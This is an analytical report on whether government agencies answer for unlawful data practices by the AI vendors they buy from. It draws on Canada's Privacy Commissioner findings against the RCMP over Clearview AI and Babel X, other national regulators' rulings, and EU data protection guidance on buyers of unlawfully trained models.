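# Government responsibility for AI bought from vendors

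## What does it mean for a government to be answerable for AI it buys?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to search police records, review permit applications, answer residents' questions and help decide who receives a benefit, and they buy most of these systems from private companies. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 officials in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that five of the cities could not build their own AI. Here, an agency is any public body that buys or uses AI, from a city department to a national police force, and a vendor is the company that sold it the system, whether that company built, adapted or only resold it. If the vendor broke the law in making or running the system, the agency can say that the vendor is responsible for the breach.

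Phone location data is a simple case, involving a database instead of AI. Gravy Analytics, a US data broker, and its subsidiary Venntel sold records of where people's phones had been. In December 2024, the FTC (Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator) alleged that the two companies had collected and used this data for commercial and government purposes without verifiable consent, and that Gravy had continued after learning that consumers had not given informed consent. According to Free Press, an advocacy group, one commissioner wrote that Venntel's public clients reportedly included the Department of Homeland Security. By the FTC's account, an official at such a client who looked up a phone was searching a database that the vendor had no right to compile. The companies settled. The final order, which the FTC (2025) announced a month later, bars both from using sensitive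 location data or passing it to anyone else, with a narrow exception for national security and law enforcement.

That order binds the sellers. As for the buyers, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had already found that three of the department's agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement, bought and used commercial phone location data without first completing the required privacy impact assessment (DHS OIG, 2023). This was a failure in the agencies' own procedure. Neither the order nor the inspector general's finding settles whether a buyer should also answer for how its vendor obtained the data. There is an accountability gap when a vendor's unlawful act helps an agency do its work but no one can hold the agency responsible for relying on it.

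The gap is harder to see with AI. A model learns from training data, which may be text, images or records, but nobody can search the model for a particular record as they could search a database. Training data is unlawful if someone collected, copied or used it in breach of privacy, copyright or other law. An agency may benefit from such data without ever handling it.

### From stated need to renewal

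*AI and Procurement* (Sloane, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) divides a public purchase into six steps. The agency defines a need, then writes a request for proposals, which describes the problem and invites companies to offer solutions. Companies submit competing bids (the tender), and an official or panel picks a winner (the award). The agency and the vendor then negotiate a contract, and the vendor carries it out. Practice is often less orderly, and Sloane and colleagues note that vendors or consultants sometimes shape the agency's account of its need or create the impression of one. The agency has then partly chosen a product before deciding what to check.

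Due diligence means the checks a buyer makes on a vendor and its product before and during the contract. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten evaluators scored each bidder from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. A scorecard like this would not cover the legality of the training data unless someone added it. Several officials also reported that vendors gave basic information about their systems only on request.

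The contract determines who bears which risk. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover the other's losses from a specified legal claim. As one procurement specialist asked, "Will the vendor cover [the city] if we get sued for bias?" A flow-down is a term that the main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors, which matters when a subcontractor trained the model. However, when the Federation of American Scientists (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use*, it classed 77% of their provisions as standard boilerplate. Provisions on transparency made up 5.3%, and those on fairness and accountability 2.4%.

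When a contract ends, the agency renews it, renegotiates it or leaves. Some of the state contracts run for a decade or more, and renewing an older technology contract can bring in AI that the original did not include. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, officials often did not renegotiate, and once harms appeared, three of them regretted the terms they had accepted. Renewal deserves more attention in arguments about responsibility, because an agency that knew nothing of a breach when it first signed may know much more by then, after a regulator has acted or a newspaper has reported it.

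Agencies can shorten this sequence in two ways. Under a framework contract, one or more vendors agree to terms in advance, and agencies later place orders without running a full new tender each time. US states do something similar through cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other governments adopt. An agency using these contracts relies on checks that someone else made, perhaps for another purpose. In a direct award, an agency gives the contract to a chosen vendor without competition, so it loses the chance to compare vendors' answers.

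### Which link knows where the data came from

Four or five organisations may come between the person who took a photograph and the officer who searches for a face. The usual chain looks like this, though one company can fill several roles in it.

| Link | Its part | What it can know about the data's origin |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Creates, gathers or supplies the material | How it obtained its own share, and on what terms |
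| Model developer | Selects and combines the data and trains the model | More than anyone else, with blind spots where it scraped the web |
| Integrator | Adapts the model or builds a product around it | The data it added itself; often little about the rest |
| Reseller | Holds the contract and passes the product on | What the companies above it disclose |
| Agency | Puts the product to use | What the vendor discloses |

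*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 9,700 organisations, based on relationships extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. The network contains loops, in which users' data improves models further up the chain. A government agency can be a source of data. One permit-review product had learned from project files that municipal permitting departments had shared with the vendor. Members of the public can also supply data without knowing it. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) points out that datasets scraped from across the internet can have many creators, some of them unknown.

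Model developers know the most about their models but publish little of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

Some vendors disclose little about their AI's training data because they don't know much about it themselves. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed copies of a form that the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, gives to AI vendors. On training data, 22 of the 39 offered little or no relevant information. One vendor wrote that its dataset was "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without further detail.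 In interviews, vendors said that competitors could obtain their answers through public-records laws. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) likewise describes vendors invoking trade secrets to keep training data from scrutiny. But many of the vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study had built on another company's model and could not see its original training data or the licences behind it, so agencies often contract with companies that could not provide this information even if they wanted to.

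European law classifies these organisations by function, under two overlapping sets of rules. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while the deployer uses it. Under data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An agency that runs a bought system is normally its deployer and often a controller too. An integrator can be the provider of a finished system even if it did not train the model inside it.

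### What "accountable" can mean

People who say a government should be accountable for AI it buys may have any of three requirements in mind, and an agency can meet one while failing another.

People who call an agency answerable for AI it bought may mean that it is legally responsible for a breach, so that a court or regulator can hold it liable. Moral philosophy usually ties blame to causing harm through some fault, and an agency that bought a finished product did not cause the unlawful copying that went into making it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue that accountability can reach further, because a society may designate people as accountable for having deep pockets, being able to explain what happened or holding a certain position. Their examples include government procurers. The law can also extend responsibility through a non-delegable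 duty, which stays with the agency even when a contractor does the work.

Being answerable can also mean that the agency must explain and justify its conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, whether formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. Publishing documents is not enough, because nobody in particular has to read them or reply. On this definition, an agency may have to give a full account even if only the vendor broke the law, because the forum is examining the agency's own decision to buy the product and keep using it. Giving that account is harder at the end of a long supply chain. *AI Supply Chains* (2025)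 shows this for explanations of a model's individual predictions. A downstream developer who cannot probe the upstream model has to build on explanations from others, and the result becomes less reliable with each step.

The last meaning of being answerable is providing a remedy. Somebody has to stop the use, delete the records, reopen the decision or pay compensation, and the body best placed to do so may have done nothing wrong. If a benefits office refused a claim with the help of an unlawful system, only the office can decide the claim again, while the vendor can offer money at most. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) include the general principle that rights must be matched with effective remedies. A later UN working group report, *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), applies this principle to AI that states buy and says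 existing routes to a remedy are struggling to keep up.

### What the vendor did wrong

An agency's connection to a breach also depends on the type of breach. If a vendor trains its AI on unlawful data, the breach may be complete before the agency is involved, yet the agency is paying for a product of that breach. Canadian privacy commissioners found this kind of breach at Clearview AI, whose face-search tool Canadian police forces had used.

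A vendor that breaks the law while running the service does so while the agency is using it, often with the agency's data. An IT director told Johnson and colleagues that a colleague had used a free transcription tool without "a consensual model for data collection", which risked passing residents' information to a company that could train on it. He did not allege a breach of law, but a public employee could easily set one in motion by uploading a file. The vendor's act is easier to treat as the government's when the vendor is running a service for it. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, for instance, covers private actors when they act on behalf of public authorities, whereas a company that trained its model years earlier, for any customer, was acting for itself.

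A vendor may also commit wrongdoing unrelated to the contract, such as tax fraud or price-fixing in another line of business. This may be a good reason to refuse to deal with the company, but it creates no accountability gap in the sense used here, because the wrongdoing does not help the agency do its work.

Training and running are harder to separate in live services. According to the FTC, Gravy and Venntel took in signals from more than a billion devices every day. A customer of such a feed benefits from new collection while it subscribes, so it cannot say the breach ended before the contract began.

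### Should the buyer answer for it?

The first argument for leaving liability with the vendor is that the vendor and its suppliers chose the data and can change how they collect it, while the buyer may not know the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user of a system may be unaware of a risk: suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not know of the risk themselves, or the risk may emerge only when several companies' components interact. Penalising a buyer for something it could not discover prevents little harm. Regulators can also reach the vendor directly, and one order against a data broker changes what every customer receives, whereas regulators would have to act against buyers one city at a time. Taxpayers would pay the penalties against government buyers, and some of those taxpayers are the people whose data the vendor took.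 Small agencies might respond to liability by buying only from the few companies rich enough to offer a credible indemnity. International human rights law also gives this position some support, since under the United Nations principles states are not responsible for private abuse merely because it occurred.

Under the same principles, a state may be in breach when the abuse is attributable to it or when it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress it. States keep their obligations when they contract out services that affect human rights, and the principles treat public purchasing as an opportunity to promote respect for those rights. Purchasing matters because each sale makes the unlawful collection more profitable, and a vendor whose customers don't care about its methods can treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

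Governments also use AI in decisions that other customers cannot make, such as whether to arrest people, detain them or stop their benefits. Hickok (2022), in *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems*, observes that a person subject to a public system has little chance to opt out of it and cannot easily challenge the purchase, which is partly why the public holds agencies to a higher standard than companies. Governments could also use vendors to evade legal limits. A limit on what the police may collect loses much of its force if they can buy the same material from a company that ignored the law.

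An agency that asks about training data and is told only of "proprietary methods" knows that it lacks the information, so signing anyway is its own decision. This weakens the agency's strongest defense, that it could not have known. Some vendors also disclose more than others. In the index by Wan and colleagues, IBM scored 95 out of 100 while the two lowest companies scored 14, so an agency can sometimes choose a more open vendor. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains in detail why users may lack this knowledge, yet it would still hold the regulated user primarily responsible and add the companies up the supply chain alongside it. The case still in dispute is one where no vendor can vouch for its data and the agency must choose between an unverified product and none. Without the product, a permit office would work more slowly. A police force might leave a crime unsolved, but it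 is also the buyer with the most power to harm someone whose data should never have been in the system.

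## What happened when police bought a tool built on unlawfully collected data?

Canada's national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), used Clearview AI's face-search tool for about nine months. In 2021 the country's Privacy Commissioner found that the force had broken federal privacy law by obtaining photographs from Clearview that the company had gathered unlawfully. The RCMP rejected the finding. Its dispute with the Commissioner, which resumed over a second product, tests most of the arguments an agency can make that only the vendor is responsible for the vendor's breach.

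Clearview, a US company, had scraped more than three billion images from websites without the consent of the people in them. When a customer uploads a photo of a face, Clearview's software maps its features, searches the database for similar faces and shows the likely matches, each with a link to the web page it came from. The federal Commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia investigated the company together and found that it had broken federal and provincial privacy law. They published this finding in February 2021, and it covered only the vendor. Four months later, the federal Commissioner published findings on the buyer in *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2021).

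### 78 uses, 521 searches

The RCMP bought two Clearview licences in October 2019 for its child exploitation centre, and its members opened 17 free trial accounts. When the Commissioner asked in January 2020 whether the force used Clearview, it said no. The RCMP's privacy staff had consulted the force's technical experts, none of whom knew about the accounts. The force corrected its answer only after news broke that someone had stolen Clearview's client list, which named the RCMP.

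The RCMP then said it used the tool mainly to find and rescue children who were victims of online sexual abuse. In May 2020 it counted 78 uses: 19 to identify victims, 14 to find suspects who were evading police, and 45 to test the tool on officers, other volunteers or objects. Clearview's own records showed 521 searches, only 33 of them from accounts labelled for victim identification. The RCMP explained that one use could involve several searches, for instance of the same child at different ages. The Commissioner accepted that this was conceivable but did not think it accounted for the searches, and treated the 443 beyond the reported 78, about 85% of the total, as unexplained. If the RCMP's explanation is right, the unexplained share is smaller. But the force had not tracked searches made outside investigations, so Clearview had a more complete record of police use than the RCMP did.

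Government policy also required the RCMP to do a privacy impact assessment, a study of a new programme's privacy risks, before starting the programme. The force did only a preliminary checklist, between March and June 2020. Clearview left the Canadian market in July, before the RCMP had done a full assessment. The RCMP would have had to answer for these failures even if Clearview had obtained every image lawfully.

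### From the vendor's breach to the buyer's

The Commissioner's main finding was that the RCMP breached section 4 of the Privacy Act, which allows a federal institution to collect personal information only if it relates directly to an "operating program or activity" of that institution. Photographs of faces are personal information, and the RCMP collected them when Clearview displayed the matches. The Commissioner did not dispute that investigating crime is an RCMP activity, but interpreted section 4 as covering only activities that fall within the institution's legal authority and respect the general rule of law. Clearview had collected the images without the consent the law required, so taking them from Clearview fell outside the RCMP's legitimate activities. The Commissioner argued that any other reading would let institutions advance their mandates "while rewarding organizations whose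 personal information collection practices are unlawful".

Clearview's breach does not clearly make what the police did unlawful. Section 4 concerns the link between the information and the institution's work, and it does not mention where the information came from. The law that Clearview broke binds companies. If no other rule forbade the RCMP to look at the results, it is circular to say that the collection breached section 4 because it was already unlawful. The Commissioner relies on "the general rule of law" to connect Clearview's breach to the RCMP's conduct. A court might agree, since Canadian courts treat privacy statutes as close to constitutional in importance and read them generously. Or it might hold that Parliament must create so large a duty in express words. In the same report, the Commissioner urged Parliament to amend the Act to state the duty clearly.

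The common law provides a second basis for finding a breach, which would apply even if Clearview's scraping were lawful. Canadian courts first ask whether a police action falls within a police duty. If it does, they decide whether the action is a justifiable use of police power by considering how important the duty is, how necessary the action is and how far it intrudes on liberty and privacy. The RCMP could not say what most of its searches were for, so it could hardly show that it had considered even the first question. The Commissioner also said that using a service built on billions of images of innocent people was a major intrusion by the state.

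The section 4 argument works because Clearview's customers see the scraped photographs. If an agency instead buys a model trained on unlawfully collected records, it may receive only a risk score or a summary about someone who isn't in those records. The agency then collects no information about the people in the records, so the Commissioner's reading of section 4 would not clearly apply.

### Relying on the vendor's word

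The RCMP replied that section 4 does not expressly require an institution to confirm a private company's authority to collect data. It called such a duty unreasonable because it had no expertise in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which applies to companies. It also said it had reasonably relied on Clearview's assurance that the images all came from publicly available information.

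That assurance did not show that the collection was legal. Under PIPEDA, a company can skip consent for "publicly available" information only if it falls into one of a few categories set by regulation, such as entries in a telephone directory that people can opt out of. The Commissioner has repeatedly found that social media profiles do not qualify. Even if anyone could view the images, as Clearview said, the company could still have broken the law by collecting them. The RCMP needed to check Clearview's statement against the regulation, but the Commissioner found that the force had taken no active steps to verify it.

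The RCMP's position is stronger if judged only on what it could have known in October 2019. Canadian regulators did not announce their finding against Clearview until seven months after the force had lost access to the tool. The RCMP accepted that "apparent unlawfulness" by a vendor might affect its own power to collect, but said this was not such a case. That concession weakened its first reply, because it means a vendor's breach can matter under section 4 even though the section does not expressly say so. The remaining dispute is about how hard a buyer must look for a breach. The RCMP's claim that any unlawfulness was not apparent also became weaker over time. The media raised concerns about Clearview prominently in January 2020, yet the RCMP told the Commissioner that it would keep using the tool for child exploitation cases and other emergencies, and it did so until Clearview withdrew.

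The Commissioner's 2021 reasoning also has a difficulty, because it would put a careful buyer in breach if a vendor deceived it about unlawful practices. On that reasoning, the RCMP was in breach because Clearview was, whatever the RCMP knew. Yet the Commissioner described the RCMP's duty as one "to inform itself" about its partners' practices, and a careful buyer could do that and still be deceived. The Commissioner recommended training, a system for tracking new kinds of collection, and assessments before collection starts, which fit a duty of care better. The RCMP agreed to all of these recommendations while still denying that it had broken the law, and in March 2021 it set up a vetting unit, the National Technology Onboarding Program.

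### The vetting programme meets Babel X

Babel X, made by the US company Babel Street, lets police search social media, the dark web and phone location data in one place, along with paid databases compiled by other companies. The RCMP obtained one licence for a central surveillance project in April 2020. It obtained 16 more in December 2021, seven months after promising "fulsome privacy assessments" of outside companies' data collection. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation of the RCMP's collection of open-source information under Project Wide Awake* (2024), a new Commissioner examined whether the RCMP had kept that promise.

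The Commissioner confirmed in March 2023 that the promised structures existed. The next month the vetting programme provisionally approved Babel X. For each of the dozens of data sources behind the product, the RCMP had written a description of less than half a page, linked to the source's privacy policy and ticked "yes" or "no" to show which topics the policy covered. It entered no risks for any source in the form's risk column.

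In a 72-page draft privacy assessment, the RCMP wrote that Babel Street did not scrape the internet and that police did not use the platform to enter sites requiring a login. But one supplier of dark-web data stated on its website that an estimated 60% of its data came from sources requiring some form of authenticated access. Its licence warned that search results "may be illegal for Customer to access or possess". The RCMP had described another source as able to focus on "infiltrating and maintaining access to closed sources". A third source, a location app, promised its users that partners could use its location technology only to benefit people who had opted in, yet the RCMP noted no problem with police searching it. The checklist was poorly designed to find such problems. For example, the dark-web supplier's privacy policy covered its treatment of customers like the RCMP, but not the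 people whose data it scraped.

The RCMP's first defence was that it did not collect anything from Babel X. An officer who found a useful post there would open a separate window, find the same post on the original site and copy it from there. The Commissioner answered that the officer had still obtained the information through Babel X, regardless of where they recorded it. The RCMP also said that its 2021 promise covered only its own compliance with section 4, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to assess third parties' data collection.

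The RCMP's remaining defence expanded on the "unreasonable burden" objection. The force said that Babel Street's contracts with its suppliers were commercially protected and that prying into them could lead to litigation. The RCMP's own contract already required Babel Street to obey PIPEDA, and Babel Street's contracts required suppliers to follow "all applicable laws and regulations". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department, had advised in July 2023 that institutions needed only to write suitable privacy protections into their contracts.

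The Commissioner replied that the buyer needs a "reasonable level of assurance", and that nobody had asked for a forensic audit or a formal investigation. To get that assurance, the buyer must understand what kinds of personal information the vendor collects, from which sources, how and on what legal basis, and how the police intend to use it. The vendor may carry out the assessment itself if it formally attests to the detailed conclusions and supplies supporting material. The buyer should also consider serious concerns that regulators or others have raised publicly. Clear and specific contract clauses may be enough for a low-risk service, but a tool this intrusive requires more than a general promise to obey the law.

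This reply defeats the objection for the three sources described above, because the warning signs were in documents that the RCMP held or could read online. The reply is weaker when a vendor refuses to answer. Babel Street declined to tell even the Commissioner about its data sources, citing trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements, and the RCMP said that Babel X could add new sources from time to time. Police cannot obtain reasonable assurance about a source that nobody will describe. For the riskiest material, the Commissioner recommended that the RCMP stop collecting from sources behind logins until it had reviewed each one. In such cases police have to do without a tool, as they do whenever the law limits how they investigate. That burden does little to justify having no duty at all, but it is a strong reason to want Parliament to define one.

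The RCMP refused to stop and would not commit to a 12-month deadline for measures its own privacy assessment had recommended. The Commissioner recorded the complaint as unresolved but did not find that the RCMP had breached section 4, because too little was known about how Babel Street and its suppliers obtained their data. In 2021 the Commissioner could rely on a completed investigation of Clearview. Without an investigation of the vendor, a buyer that learns little about that vendor is harder to find in breach, which is the opposite of what a duty to check should achieve.

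The same investigation also covered Social Studio, a marketing tool that the RCMP used to search social media. The RCMP had not adequately assessed this tool either, but the Commissioner saw no sign that it had collected data unlawfully and found no breach of section 4. So even on the Commissioner's reading, failing to check a tool does not by itself breach section 4. The vendor must also have collected data unlawfully, and someone must be able to prove it.

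### Neither Parliament nor a court has settled it

Parliament does not appear to have made the amendment the Commissioner requested in 2021. In 2024 the Commissioner still presented the reading of section 4 as the office's own view and cited no judgment that adopted it, and no court appears to have ruled on it since. The Privacy Act makes a ruling unlikely. Under the Act, people can go to the Federal Court when an institution refuses them access to their own records, but not to challenge how the institution collected those records. The Commissioner can recommend that an institution make changes but cannot order it to.

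The government has moved further through internal policy. The Treasury Board issued a notice that took effect in August 2023, weeks after the advice the RCMP relied on. In it, the Board told institutions using an outside data provider to "take care to ensure" that the provider had obtained personal information legitimately and legally. The Commissioner cited the notice as support. The notice sets an expectation for federal institutions, but a person whose photograph ends up in a police search cannot easily enforce it.

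Courts have said more about Clearview itself. After the joint investigation, the three provincial regulators issued orders against the company, which challenged all of them. According to the law firm Osler's summary of the British Columbia appeal, Clearview argued that the province's privacy act could not constitutionally apply to it, that the commissioner had misread the act, and that the order was unnecessary, unenforceable or too broad. Justice Iyer (2026) dismissed the appeal in February for a unanimous court in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. According to Carters' *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI* (2026), the order requires the company to stop offering certain facial recognition services in the province and to make best efforts both to stop collecting residents' facial data without consent and to delete what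 it has.

The court's reasons are also relevant to the RCMP's defence that the images were public. The act's exception for publicly available information covers publications such as magazines, books and newspapers. As Canadian Lawyer reports, the court distinguished these from social media sites, where users create most of the content. The court also agreed that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for collecting such sensitive data. In April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal further. That court's docket, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), showed no decision as of early June.

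Alberta's result was more mixed. A judge there upheld the provincial order in May 2025. The judge also found parts of the province's privacy act unconstitutional, according to Mondaq's *Recent Decision Marks a New Era for Alberta's Privacy Laws*. In *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, law professor Teresa Scassa called the ruling a partial victory for the commissioner. Alberta's Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 9 October 2026, according to *Judicial Reviews* (2021, since updated), a page from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta. In March 2025, a Quebec court partly granted Clearview's request to keep material confidential, but DWW, another law firm, found no decision there on the main challenge.

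None of these cases decides whether a police customer has also broken the law. They matter to police because the Commissioner's section 4 finding against the RCMP depends on Clearview having collected the images unlawfully. If a higher court held that the collection was lawful, that finding would lose its basis, and only the objections to the RCMP's own conduct would remain.

### Sweden and Australia blamed the police for their own conduct

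Swedish police employees had also used Clearview, in some cases without the force's authorisation. In February 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the force 2.5 million kronor, roughly €250,000. It found that the force had unlawfully processed biometric data, had not carried out a required impact assessment and had lacked adequate measures to ensure that staff complied with the law. The force was responsible for its employees' use of the tool because it was the data controller. The authority also ordered it to train staff, to inform people, where confidentiality rules allowed, that their data had been sent to Clearview, and to do what it could to have Clearview erase that data.

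In Australia, members of a federal police unit that combats child exploitation tried Clearview between late 2019 and January 2020. The Australian Information Commissioner found in October 2021 that Clearview had breached national privacy law by collecting Australians' biometric data without consent. In a separate decision the next month, the commissioner found that the Australian Federal Police had failed to complete a privacy impact assessment or take reasonable steps to put proper privacy practices in place. The commissioner ordered staff training and an independent review of those practices.

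Neither the Swedish nor the Australian regulator held the police responsible for Clearview's scraping. The Australian regulator had just ruled against Clearview and could have built on that ruling, as its Canadian counterpart did. The Swedish and Australian approach is easier to defend in court because it relies on duties that the law explicitly places on the police, but it leaves more of the accountability gap open. A force that completed its impact assessment, trained its officers and limited its searches could meet much of what these regulators required while using photographs that the vendor had no right to hold. It would still have to justify its own use of biometric data, and a regulator could then consider where the photographs came from.

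The Dutch data protection authority took a view closer to Canada's. When it announced a €30.5 million fine against Clearview in September 2024, it warned that the company's breach made it illegal for Dutch organisations to use the service. France, Italy and Greece had already fined the company €20 million each, and the EU has since banned AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping.

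Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022, and the company has argued that UK data protection law does not cover a service it provides to foreign police. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the campaign group Privacy International disputes any such exemption in a case listed for 19 to 21 October 2026. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview also denies that its technology monitors people's behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business. If Clearview won on jurisdiction while police elsewhere kept saying that the data was the vendor's responsibility, the people in the photographs would have nobody to hold to account.

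### The governments still buying

Clearview continues to sell to governments, chiefly in the United States. Canadian and European rulings do not bind American agencies, and scraping that breaks the law in British Columbia may be lawful where the buyer is. But these agencies can no longer say that nobody has questioned how Clearview obtained its images. Pipitone reported in September 2026, in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*, that airport police in Nashville have used the tool since May 2020, a period that covers almost all the rulings described here. In a July 2026 story on Cushing and Masnick's page *clearview*, Cushing named Immigration and Customs Enforcement among the company's paying customers.

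Some agencies started using the tool before formally buying it. In 2026, the Bureau of Indian Affairs, part of the US Interior Department, published a notice that it wanted to buy six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations without competitive bidding. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found from the bureau's records that the tool had already been running there for months. Similarly, RCMP officers ran searches on trial accounts before the institution considered the law.

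*Clearview AI人臉辨識擴及美哥執法機關 哥國四年砸174萬美元引發隱私疑慮* (2026), a summary by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 of reporting by the trade publication Biometric Update, gives prices for several other purchases. The criminal investigation arm of the US tax agency subscribed for $63,000 in March 2026. Police in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, renewed for three years at $16,500, $22,500 and $28,500. At these prices, a full legal review of the vendor could cost more than a year's subscription. The objection that reviews are too burdensome therefore has some force for a city police department, but much less for a national force or a group of cities that could share one review.

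Two Texas counties hesitated over contracts. Cameron County approved one for $15,000 a year, on condition that it passed a legal review. *Harris County to consider AI facial recognition contract and flood mitigation funding* (Thomason, 2026) reports that commissioners in Harris County, which includes Houston, were due to discuss a Clearview contract on 19 November. The sheriff's office withdrew the $288,000 proposal because it was not ready, 商傳媒 reports.

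The largest spending in that account is in Colombia, where police contracts for Clearview totalled about six billion pesos, or $1.74 million, over four years. In April 2026 the US embassy in Bogotá also sought to buy licences for a Colombian police unit. Colombia's Attorney General's Office said it had no formal agreement or operating rules with the police for using the platform. The police investigation directorate did negotiate one protection for itself, a clause that forbids the supplier to mention the police or the directorate in any publicity. A buyer with enough leverage to get that clause could also have asked Clearview what legal basis it had for collecting its photographs.

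## Under European data protection law, must a buyer check how a model was trained?

Canada's Privacy Act has no rule about how a vendor obtained its data, so the Privacy Commissioner had to read one into it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives regulators a firmer starting point, because Article 5 requires every controller to process personal data lawfully and to be able to demonstrate that it does. An AI model can retain some of the personal data it was trained on. An agency that runs such a model is processing data about people it may never have dealt with, and must be able to show that this is lawful.

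In 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree common positions, whether unlawful training affects the later use of a model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says this depends on whether personal data remains in the model and whether the organisation using the model also trained it. Under the opinion, someone who buys a finished model containing personal data should make an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer trained it unlawfully.

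Suppose a city buys a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing benefit. The developer trained the model on posts from online forums where people discussed their rent and debts. Two years into the contract, a regulator finds that the developer had no legal basis for using the posts.

### Who controls the training and who controls the use

Whether an organisation is a controller depends on the facts, whatever the contract calls it. One company can be the controller for training a model and a processor when it later runs that model for a customer. Organisations that decide together why and how to use data are joint controllers.

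| What the city does | Controller of the training | Controller of the use |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a finished model on its own servers | Developer | City |
| Subscribes to a chatbot that the developer runs on the city's instructions | Developer | City, with the developer as its processor |
| Has the developer train a model on the city's benefit files for the city's purposes | City, with the developer as its processor | City |
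| Lets the developer train later versions on residents' chats | Developer, perhaps jointly with the city | City |

In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU held that an online shop with Facebook's Like button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for earlier or later operations that the shop had no part in deciding. On that reasoning, a city that buys a finished chatbot is not a controller of its training.

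A city that commissions a system is more likely to share responsibility for the developer's conduct than one that buys a finished system. In 2023 the same court considered a Lithuanian public health centre that had asked a company to build a Covid-19 app but never completed the purchase. The court held that the centre could still be a controller because it had helped decide why and how the app would process data.

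### One chatbot in three situations

If the city had the chatbot trained unlawfully on its own benefit files, the breach is the city's. A regulator can order the city to delete the data, and the city then cannot keep using it in the model. Without such an order, the EDPB wants regulators to examine whether training and use had separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for the training affects the use. The same analysis applies to a developer that trains a chatbot and runs it for the public as sole controller.

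More often, the city buys a finished model that the developer also sells to others. The developer is then responsible for the training, and the city is responsible for its own processing of any personal data the model retains. The EDPB tells regulators judging the city to consider whether it made an appropriate assessment. That assessment should cover the source of the data, including whether it came from a data breach, and any finding by a regulator or court that the developer broke the GDPR, because a buyer "could not ignore" such a finding.

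How thoroughly a buyer must check depends partly on the risk that using the model creates for the people whose data trained it. Agencies are more used to assessing risks to the people they serve. The city would have to assess how easily the chatbot could reveal a forum user's debts to a stranger. A model with strong filters on its answers needs less scrutiny than a tool like Clearview's. A declaration of conformity under the AI Act, in which the provider of a high-risk system states that it complies with data protection law, can count in the buyer's favour but is not conclusive.

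When the city signed the contract, no regulator had ruled against the developer. The city would have an assessment to show if it had asked which forums the posts came from and on what legal basis the developer used them, and had tested the answers. It would have very little if it had accepted a reply about "proprietary methods". Either way, the later finding changes the city's position, because the city processes the retained data every day the chatbot runs. The GDPR also requires controllers to review and update their compliance measures where necessary. The city can no longer claim that it didn't know, and it has to decide whether it can justify keeping the chatbot.

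The EDPB leaves the effect of the developer's breach on the buyer to case-by-case judgement. It does not settle what happens to a city whose careful check missed the breach, whereas under the Canadian Commissioner's 2021 reasoning that city would have been in breach. European regulators may find it easier to act when the vendor stays silent. The city, as controller, has to demonstrate compliance, so a regulator could fault it for having no record of any check, even before anyone had proved a breach by the vendor.

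But a missing assessment may not make the city's use of the chatbot unlawful. In a 2023 ruling that the EDPB cites, the Court of Justice held that failing to keep required records, or to make a joint-controller agreement, does not by itself make processing unlawful in the sense that gives a person the right to have their data erased. By the same logic, a regulator could reprimand a city for not checking but let it keep using the chatbot.

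The city is in a much better position if the developer made the model anonymous before selling it. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so in the EDPB's view the unlawful training should not affect the city's use of the model. The city must still comply with the GDPR when it processes the names and incomes residents type in, but the developer's earlier breach does not make that processing unlawful. Regulators can still act against the developer.

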